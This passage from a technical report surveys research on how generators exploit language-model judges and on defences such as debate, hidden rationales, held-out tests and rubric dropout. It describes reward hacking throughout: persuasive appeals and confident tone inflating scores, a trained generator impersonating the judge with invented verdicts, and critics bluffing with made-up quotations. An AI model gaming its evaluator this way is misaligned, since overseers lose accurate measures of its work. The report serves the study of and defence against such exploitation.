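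- Consistency: the judge has supposedly given similar solutions high scores before.
- Majority: most people supposedly agree with the solution.
- Authority: an expert has supposedly checked it.
- Flattery: the judge is perceptive enough to see its merit.
- Reciprocity: the writer's effort deserves fair treatment in return.
- Pity: the writer did their best in difficult circumstances.
- Identity: a model built for logic should naturally agree.

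Majority and authority are false claims about the solution, and consistency is a false claim about the judge. The other four are mostly rhetoric.

Mathematics is a clean test because a persuasive appeal doesn't change whether an answer is correct. The grading instructions also mentioned clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could deserve some points, but none of the appeals makes a solution clearer or more complete. A consistent change in score is therefore an error. The table gives the percentage change in score for six of the judges and five of the appeals, averaged over the six benchmarks.

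| Judge | Consistency | Authority | Majority | Reciprocity | Pity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7.9 | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +2.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4.0 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.9 | +4.6 | +0.6 | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.2 | −2.7 | −2.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | +1.7 | −1.0 | −4.5 | +1.6 | −1.8 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but they count any rise in score as a successful attack. The appeals raised Qwen2.5 14B's scores in 40 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, but raised GPT-4o's in only 14 and more often lowered them. Even the consistency appeal raised GPT-4o's scores by an average of only about 0.05 points, on wrong solutions that it already rated around 3 out of 5. The largest increase was on the benchmark with 40 questions, where Llama 3.2 1B, a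 very small model, raised its average score from 3.07 to 4.69 when told that an expert had checked the solution. The same appeal added at most 5.2% on the other benchmarks.

Reciprocity, which involves no false claim about the mathematics, raised scores in 23 of 24 comparisons across GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two larger Qwen models. The unmodified solutions had no added sentence, so extra text of any kind may account for some of the effect. Combining appeals raised scores further. With Qwen2.5 14B, consistency and identity together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone. An archive could accumulate appeals in a similar way.

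Persuasive appeals still biased the judge when it compared two solutions side by side. The researchers had Qwen2.5 14B compare pairs of solutions to 100 questions, in both orders, and added appeals to only one solution in each pair. Without the appeals, that solution won 36% of the comparisons. Six of the seven appeals raised its share, with the appeal to consistency raising it the most, to 42%. The other solution's share barely changed (41% to 40.5%), so nearly all the extra wins came from comparisons that had been ties.

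Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language then appeared in the judge's own reasoning. Hwang and colleagues tried these prompts with one judge on one benchmark, so other judges may respond differently.

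### A plausible explanation can be enough

Newer judges can be misled without special rhetoric. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5. Techniques that sounded more persuasive were no more effective.

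The explanations also made judges 10.7 points less likely to reject correct answers. On average, the judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Generic text that didn't support the particular answer had no such effect. Like any uniform bias, this leniency would matter mainly in a search with a yes-or-no filter, such as OMNI-EPIC's.

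Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Cautionary prompts had uneven effects. An instruction to judge conservatively raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

### When there is no correct answer

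A judge of interestingness has no correct answer to check a persuasive argument against, and framing can be part of what makes the work good. The wording of a story accounts for much of its interest, and a research proposal that explains why its question matters gives the judge useful information. People may therefore disagree about whether a rewrite has left the content unchanged. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that automated discoveries are trustworthy when an external verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts as a discovery. Of the 24 working systems they examined, only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

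Peer review is closer to judging interestingness than mathematics is. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in a confident style and a cautious one, and was told to preserve the research content. Six model reviewers scored each version on its own, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21% of the papers passed the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious version.

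Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer most sensitive to a confident tone, but its scores for the original papers also agreed best with those of human reviewers. By the researchers' measure, it agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with one another. A judge can therefore agree with people on ordinary papers and still be influenced by tone.

Much of the effect came from reviewers penalizing caution. All six scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were also further from normal writing, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words versus 1.5 in the originals. Some of these hedges may have changed the meaning, since "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". An automated check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1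 and the confident ones 0.965.

False labels can also sway judges of creative writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favored responses labeled as the work of an expert over those of unknown origin, but almost never mentioned the label in their written reasons, so someone reading only those reasons would miss its influence. None of these experiments tested the same appeals on judgments of both mathematics and interestingness, so it remains an inference that judgments of interestingness are more vulnerable.

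### Papers that model reviewers prefer

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated repeated rounds of writing, review and revision. It had DeepSeek models write a matching paper for each of 100 human-written ICLR papers. The models predicted experimental results instead of running experiments, and they could claim no larger improvements than the matching human paper did. GPT-5.5 gave the model-written papers an average of 5.77 out of 10 and the human papers 5.44. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the model-written papers higher, by 0.17 and 0.14 points.

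People did not share this preference in the 15 pairs where the reviewers favored the model's paper most. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written each paper, and they chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's paper in 33.3%. These results are weak evidence about the other 85 pairs, because selecting the pairs with the strongest preference also selects cases where the reviewers' errors were probably large.

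Papers with low scores went through up to six rounds of revision guided by the model reviews. After one revision, human-written papers gained 0.26 to 0.30 points, depending on the reviewer, and model-written papers gained 0.27 to 0.43. Some of the improvement was real, since people who checked a sample of 22 revised papers found that 81 of 174 problems fixable by editing had been resolved. But the papers were chosen for revision because their scores were low, so some would probably have scored higher on a second review even without changes. People did not rate the papers' overall quality from round to round, so the gains are not evidence of judge exploitation.

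Papers about the failures or risks of AI models often stayed below the acceptance threshold. Li, Gu and colleagues matched such papers with method papers that had received the same human score, and all three reviewers scored the papers on failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. A search guided by these reviewers could come to favor proposals for new methods over equally valuable proposals to find flaws in existing ones.

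### Does a search find persuasion by itself?

In most of these experiments, people or prompts added the persuasion. Studies that set out to fool automated reviewers have also succeeded. These results show that persuasion can work on some judges, though not all, when someone inserts it. They don't show whether a search would discover it unaided.

The best evidence that it can comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

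When the judge read only the generator's solution, the reward it gave kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. This is judge exploitation in the strict sense. The generator learned to use authoritative language and to insert text written as if it came from the judge or an opponent. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%, even though the judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

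In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible afterward. The generator assumed that letter 9 arrived just after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the generator's solution, which contained imagined approval from an opponent and the judge, and assurances that it was easy to follow.

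No one had put these tricks into the training data or told the generator to use them. But it had been prompted to convince a judge and prepare for an opponent, so it had some help finding them. The impersonation also goes beyond rhetoric, since it includes an invented verdict. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can learn through training how to persuade a judge. It doesn't show how often the generator would settle on tone or flattery alone, or whether an untrained generator would find the same tricks in a search with an archive.

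What the generator learned seemed to carry over easily to new questions. The gap in reward between training questions and new ones was smaller with the model judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Rewarding an opponent

Debate training adds a critic that argues against the generator before the judge decides. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one model learns both roles from separate prompts:

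1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator receives a reward r equal to the share of votes in its favor, and the critic receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Averaging eight votes reduces random variation, but all eight come from the same model and share its biases, unlike votes from a panel of different judges.

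The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers it rejects. A score of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. If the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20, even though the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96.

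MCC fell steadily in the comparison runs without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the answer key. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more when there is no answer key, because the designers can't tell when to stop training.

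Other changes to the judging process did not help. The generator exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one solution at a time. Searches that compare candidates may have the same problem, although an interestingness judge usually compares a candidate with archived work rather than with another attempt at the same question.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only by defeating the generator. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some of its criticisms identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. Limits of 50 to 150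 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

When the judge was weaker and could not reason at length, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy, even though the debaters were not always honest. The generator's replies also became aggressive, with bold type and accusations.

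### Debating whether something is interesting

Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective domains. Debate seems most promising for the parts of an interestingness rating that the judge can check. If a generator presents a game as new, a critic could point to an archived game with the same rules, and the judge could compare the two. This could help with cosmetic variation, where the main difficulty is often finding the earlier work. A critic could also point out that a promised feature is missing from the code.

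Whether a new game is worth playing is harder to settle this way. A critic that earns 1 − r is rewarded for making every candidate seem dull, and it can describe almost any invention as a combination of familiar parts. The generator might respond with safe ideas that attract few objections, which would defeat the purpose of an open-ended search. Without an answer key, the designers would also need human ratings to tell whether the critic was exposing weak ideas or persuading the judge to reject good ones.

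Many of these searches use models with fixed weights, so adding a critic to the prompt would be the easiest version to try. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, however, debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic.

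## Withholding the judge's reasons from the generator

Judges often explain their ratings in a written rationale, and many programs pass it to the generator along with the score. Withholding the rationale is a simpler defense than debate. Suppose a judge writes that a story's lighthouse setting feels fresh but that the keeper has no reason to stay there. The generator can fix the problem with the keeper. The remark about the setting mainly reveals the judge's preferences, and the generator may respond by setting many more stories in lighthouses. Withholding the rationale hides those preferences, but it also hides faults that the generator could fix.

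### What written reasons are worth

Much recent work on optimizing text favors showing the judge's reasons to the generator. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), an evaluator compares each new text with the best one so far and explains its preference. The paper argues that the explanation gives the generator a direction for improvement, whereas a search that uses only scores slows exponentially as the number of ways the text can vary grows. According to *Text2Grad* (2025), a single score also makes it hard to tell where the error is. However, the argument in *Feedback Descent* depends on assumptions about the quality of the feedback, and feedback from a judge with an exploitable weakness may not meet them.

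*Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) gives a different reason for preferring written feedback, which is that powerful models can easily game a single number. But written feedback rarely replaces the number, because a search still needs a verdict to decide which candidates to keep. Showing the generator the reasons as well gives it more information about how to get a good verdict.

Written reasons don't always help, either. *MoMHa* (2026), which describes a system that optimizes the program around a language model, compared three kinds of feedback on a synthetic text-classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% when the optimizer saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 57.0% when it saw full records of what the program had done. The paper suggests that the summaries hid which step had failed. Because the task had correct answers, the comparison shows how useful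 the feedback was, not whether a generator would exploit it. Still, it suggests that a generator may benefit more from evidence than from opinions. A search for interesting games could give the generator an error log, or the archived game most similar to the new one, and withhold the judge's opinion.

Another compromise is to use critiques to suggest changes but not to decide which ones to keep. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of ways to optimize AI agents, warns that written critiques can drift, invent problems or overfit to a few cases. The strongest systems it covers use critiques only to propose changes, and use metrics or verifiers to choose among them. Interestingness has no such metric, but one model could write the critiques and a second could decide what to keep without showing the generator its reasons.

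The judge should probably still write its reasons, even if only people read them. When Wahi had a code-quality judge give its reasons before its score instead of after, with the same rubric, exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

### Editing essays for a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of such feedback. It used 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and wrote feedback with suggestions. The same model, acting as author, then read the scores and feedback and rewrote the essay. This was repeated for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. The program kept every revision, so the pressure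 toward higher scores came from the author rewriting in response to the judge, not from selection.

Twenty-three human graders with a background in the humanities rated the essays using the same rubric. Three of them graded each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same sequence. The researchers also used an "offline" judge, which had the same model and prompt but saw only the essay it was scoring. The author did not receive its scores.

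With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. This gap indicates judge exploitation, with the human graders as the gold judge. Both sets of scores kept rising only for conventions. The offline judge, a GPT-3.5 judge that had not taken part in the editing, scored the finished essays much as people did.

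One of the published sequences shows how an author can copy a judge's feedback into an essay. A student describes winning over a reluctant choral speaking team, and the essay ends with an aside about finishing in the top three. The judge asked for more on how the experience had "shaped their leadership style". After the aside, the author added two sentences saying that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and "influenced my leadership style", but describing no new event. The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9 and praised the essay for showing how the incident had "influenced their leadership style". In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7. The paper gives no human ratings for this essay, but the added sentences do little more than repeat the judge's request.

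### Shared history

Pan and colleagues suspected that the judge and author drifted together because they read the same growing conversation. To test this, they showed each role either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences per model. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both roles saw one round, and diverged further when both saw three. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

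The amount of history cannot explain this result, because the mismatched pairs saw more in total than the pair with one round each. The judge's memory of its own requests cannot explain it either, because the judge saw at least one earlier round in every combination. Pan and colleagues propose that when one model reads the same history as both generator and judge, it misreads the rubric in the same way in both roles. That is plausible, but each combination had only 23 essays, and a gap that is significant in one combination and not in another doesn't establish that the two gaps differ.

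GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the human graders did, but the human scores rose in later rounds instead of falling. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, though the study compared only two models and always used the same model as author and judge.

The author read the judge's scores and written feedback in all four combinations, so the experiment tests whether sharing a history matters but provides no evidence about hiding the judge's reasons.

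Later work gives only weak support for separating the histories. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, then looked for 150 errors planted in them. Its reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly better than the 27.1% for reviews in the session that had produced the work. A second review in that same session scored 21.7%.

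The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage for fresh sessions over a single review in the same session. Song later excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The study also had no editing loop, so it tested how well a reviewer finds errors but not how well a judge withstands optimization.

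A second review may find more errors if it comes from a different model than if it comes from a fresh session of the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another model found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other reviewers, may just have been better at the task, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

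Tricks learned from one judge can work on another that shares neither its history nor its weights. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts about math answers, then gave the answers to a separate Qwen judge. In two of three runs, the share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted rose from about 35% to more than 60%. In the third run, where training had not raised Gemma's own pass rate, that share fell slightly.

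### Generators that never see a reason

No published experiment seems to have run the same search with and without the judge's rationales and then asked people to rate the results. But there is good evidence that hiding the rationales is not enough to prevent exploitation. In reinforcement learning the generator normally receives only a score, and both the students in *OPD Before RL* and the generator that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to exploit their judges from scores alone.

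Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found the same with a generator whose weights stayed fixed. They used GEPA, which evolves prompts much as the searches described earlier evolve stories. An optimizer model sees the answers a prompt produced on a few tasks, along with their rewards, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the new version if the average reward rises. In the main experiments, the optimizer received no written feedback.

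One task was to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and list every reason a link might be invalid. The judge read the whole response, so listing doubts honestly made it more likely to reject a link. GEPA found prompts that told the model to assert that every link was valid. Across the study's three tasks, optimization generally raised the reward and lowered the score that measured what the researchers wanted.

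In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly told the optimizers to look for such strategies, an instruction they added after the models seemed reluctant to propose exploits. The results therefore show that an optimizer looking for a weakness can find one from rewards alone, but not how often it would do so without being told to look.

Prompts have an advantage over weights because people can read them. The optimized prompts usually described the exploit in plain language. When a model removed those passages, exploitation fell and the true score rose, although the model had been told which exploit to remove.

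### How a bare score leaks

If two stories differ by one sentence and score 6 and 7, the generator can infer how much that sentence changed the score, even without the judge's reasons. Some optimizers routinely give the generator scores to compare. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how OPRO puts earlier prompts and their scores into the generator's instructions so that the model can propose something that will score higher.

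Giving the generator less of the judge's feedback slows its learning but doesn't stop it. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and a yes or no carries at most one. But a generator that can resubmit without limit, like the research agent with the novelty filter described at the start of this report, can learn a lot from yes-or-no verdicts. A generator that sees no verdicts can still learn from the archive, because everything in it has passed the judge.

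*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) studies this kind of leak in a setting where it can be measured. The paper starts from Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a learner should earn a reward for getting better at predicting or compressing its experience. In the paper's version, the learner earns its reward on a sealed audit, a fixed source of test examples that the learner cannot choose, change or inspect.

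Let L₀ be the learner's average prediction loss on the audit at the start and Lₜ its loss after step t, with lower losses being better. The reward for step t is rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ, which is negative if the learner gets worse. Over T steps, the rewards add up to

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The total reward equals the improvement from start to finish, whatever happened in between.

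The identity fails if the program ignores declines in performance and sets the reward to max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ). A learner whose loss alternates between 2 and 3 then receives a reward of 1 every time its loss returns to 2. After a hundred cycles, it has received a total reward of 100 without improving. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, the reward without deductions reached 1.42 on average while performance worsened slightly, by 0.07.

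An interestingness judge could make a similar mistake. If it compares each story only with the last few, a generator can alternate between stories set at sea and stories set in the desert, and the judge may rate every change as new.

### Overfitting a hidden test

In practice, an audit uses a finite panel of examples, and the loss on the panel differs somewhat from the true loss. Suppose the difference is never more than Δ for any model the learner can reach. The panel can then overstate the starting loss by at most Δ and understate the final loss by at most Δ, so

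total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. The difficulty lies in keeping Δ small. If the learner can reach N different models, the loss ranges from 0 to R, and the panel has n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

A larger panel makes Δ smaller, but a learner flexible enough to memorize the panel makes N so large that the bound is useless.

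To test the limit, Mittal and Gupta wrote an attacker that had no access to the test examples. It proposed changes to a model and used the score for each proposal to choose the next. It made 8,000 queries against a panel of 200 examples. The gap in the table is the progress measured on the reused panel minus the progress on fresh examples. The attack succeeds if the gap exceeds 2Δ, which was 1.64.

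| What the attacker receives | Average gap | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score on the same panel each time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| The score on a freshly drawn subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A new score only for a clear improvement | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score, released once | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Hiding the examples was not enough, because the attacker could still use the exact scores to find changes that happened to suit this panel. Rounding the scores worked because small changes no longer affected them. Using a larger panel also worked. The attack succeeded every time with up to 800 examples and never with 3,200 or more, and it also failed against the panels in the full-scale experiment. The table doesn't show how much each restriction would slow a learner making real progress.

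Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether research agents do worse with less feedback. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and predicting income from census data. Some agents received a score for every model they trained, while others were told only whether each model beat their best so far. On data reserved for the final evaluation, the agents with yes-or-no feedback matched or slightly outperformed the others on all eight tasks. The researchers suggest that the agents did not need precise scores because they mostly chose between quite different methods.

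A yes-or-no answer also keeps N small enough to count. If seven of 50 submissions are improvements, and the first always counts as one, there are "49 choose 6", or about 14 million, ways to place the other six, which is about 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the measured accuracy after the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence for all seven improvements together.

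The agents that received full scores did not overfit either, even over several hundred attempts. They had at least 5,000 validation examples per task and were trying to build good models, whereas Mittal and Gupta's attacker was designed to exploit a panel of 200. Bertran and colleagues did cause overfitting when they gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score above all else. In 38 of 102 saved models, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on reserved data.

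### Why the theorem does not cover opinions

Both studies score models' predictions against known answers, and they control the error that comes from testing on a limited sample. A language-model judge's ratings of stories can also have errors that a larger sample wouldn't correct. For example, a judge that overrates a flattering phrase will overrate it in new stories too.

The telescoping identity applies to any fixed scoring rule, so rewarding a generator for signed changes in a judge's score would stop it from earning rewards by cycling through the same outputs. But the total reward would equal the net change in the judge's score. To bound the gap between that total and the change in true worth, Δ would have to cover the judge's largest error on any output the search can reach. In the earlier example, the trick adds 6 points, so Δ would be at least 6 and the bound would permit 12 points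 of false progress.

Many interestingness judges have no fixed scoring rule, because they compare each candidate with an archive that the search is filling. Mittal and Gupta tested a related arrangement, in which the learner earned rewards for progress on data it had selected. Measured progress was about 40 times the progress on the sealed audit.

Hiding scores and rationales from the generator also does not change which outputs the judge selects. It can keep the generator from learning to produce a trick more often, but the judge will still choose the trick when it turns up by chance, as in the worked example.

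### Held-out scores and remembered objections

At the start of a run, Wahi's prompt-optimization system divides the test cases into a training set and a held-out set. The models that diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt receive only training cases. After each round, the system records the held-out pass rate but not which cases failed or why. It flags overfitting when the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't.

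On the largest suite, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. That is reasonable evidence that the improvement extended beyond the training cases. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi treats those results as little more than a check for gross failure.

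*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter rule than Wahi's for AI agents that prepare training data. The held-out examples, responses and scores must not enter the agents' memory or influence the choice of a winner or any later research decision. Under Wahi's rule, a designer who restarts a run because the held-out rate looks poor has begun to select for that rate.

A held-out set can reveal that a generator has memorized cases, but it does not correct the judge's errors. If the same judge grades both sets, boilerplate that scores well on the training cases will probably score well on the held-out cases too, as Kenton and colleagues' results suggested. A gold judge therefore needs to grade the held-out outputs.

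Wahi's system is less strict about feedback on proposed changes. A model called the Teacher reviews each change to the prompt, and if it objects, the optimizer can revise the change up to three times. The optimizer retains the earlier objections, which makes revision efficient but also teaches it what this Teacher will accept. Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third attempt "may simply be better targeted at the Teacher". Six changes the Teacher approved lowered the pass rate when the program tested them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the program reversed them. Wahi doesn't say how many of the six had been revised.

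The optimizer starts each new round without its earlier conversations, so it cannot accumulate objections over a whole run, but what it learned can survive in the prompt it has rewritten. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this persistence as the main difference between revising a single answer and revising shared instructions, since a misleading instruction can affect a whole class of later answers. Similarly, clearing the generator's conversation after every turn removes the judge's objections but leaves the accepted stories in the archive.

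## Changing judges, prompts and criteria during the run

Hiding scores and reasons slows a generator's learning, but a trick that fools the judge will keep working as long as the judging stays the same. Designers can vary the criteria, the wording of the judge's prompt or the judge model while the search runs. They can also have several models judge each candidate together. A simpler option is to keep the judge fixed and replace its overall rating with a checklist.

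### A fixed checklist

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, argue that a judge gives steadier verdicts on specific questions than on general ones. "Is this chart good?" may get a different answer each time, while "Does the chart have a title?" rarely will. Their system, MADE, uses this idea in an evolutionary search:

1. A model splits the user's request into a list of yes-or-no requirements.
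2. The generator writes four candidate solutions.
3. The judge marks each requirement as met or not and suggests improvements. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets.
4. The program keeps the best candidates, and the generator revises the top half using the judge's suggestions. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for three rounds.

On DevAI, a benchmark of 55 software projects, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best existing system. But its best solutions already met 48.5% before any evolution, so evolution accounts for 13.4 points of the 22-point lead. Evolution also lowered the number of projects that met every requirement from two (3.64%) to one (1.82%).

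These results don't show how well a checklist resists exploitation. With four candidates and three rounds, the search produced at most 16 candidates per task, and in the worked example above, selection was still helping at that size. On two of the other benchmarks, the scores came from a judge agent like the one that guided the search, so they could rise through exploitation as well as improvement. Zhao and colleagues also didn't run the same search with an overall rating, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown. The judge did give similar scores to the same chart after they added visual noise, which is evidence against random errors but doesn't rule out consistent ones.

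Interestingness is harder to split into requirements than software is. A story can have a twist and an unusual narrator and still be dull. But a checklist has the advantage of limiting how finely a search can select. Ten requirements allow only eleven possible scores, and once a story meets all ten, further changes can't raise its score.

### What longer training does to a checklist

The two-judge comparison in *Rubric Dropout*, described earlier, tested a fixed checklist under more optimization pressure. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gold judge. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

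Yang and colleagues blame criteria that never change, especially generic ones such as "well-organized" that appear in many rubrics. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy such a criterion everywhere, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The reward is

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ,

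where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The list of values of m is called a mask. Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and an answer meets the first and the last. Its full score is 6/10. If the mask drops the first criterion, the answer scores only 1/5.

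The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same question, so all 16 share one mask. With separate masks, an answer could win simply because its mask dropped the criteria it failed. The program draws a new mask at the next step. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judge calls.

Dropout doesn't change which answers earn more on average. Let δₖ be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict, so that the answer's lead over the group is u = Σ wₖδₖ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then the lead has

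mean (1 − f)u and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

When every criterion has a weight of 1, an answer that leads by 0.9 on one criterion has the same total lead as an answer that leads by 0.3 on each of three. At f = 0.5, both leads average 0.45. But the single-criterion lead has a standard deviation of 0.45 and vanishes half the time, while the three-criterion lead has a standard deviation of 0.26 and vanishes one time in eight. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about answers that excel on one criterion, which may slow the spread of a trick aimed at that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

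A trick that satisfies a generic criterion still works in at least half of the steps, so dropout should weaken exploitation rather than end it. The results for science questions fit this.

| Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

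Dropout raised the average late in training by up to 7 points, but most of the decline remained. The run with 50% dropout stayed ahead when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps. The answers also stayed more varied, which would matter in an open-ended search.

The gains on medical questions were smaller, at 1 to 2 points for the same model, and may not be reliable because nearly every result comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice in only one case, with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The average gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

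A dropout rate that is too high can also lower scores. At 60%, the medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse still, by 1.2 points. This weighting may concentrate pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

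### Near-duplicate criteria

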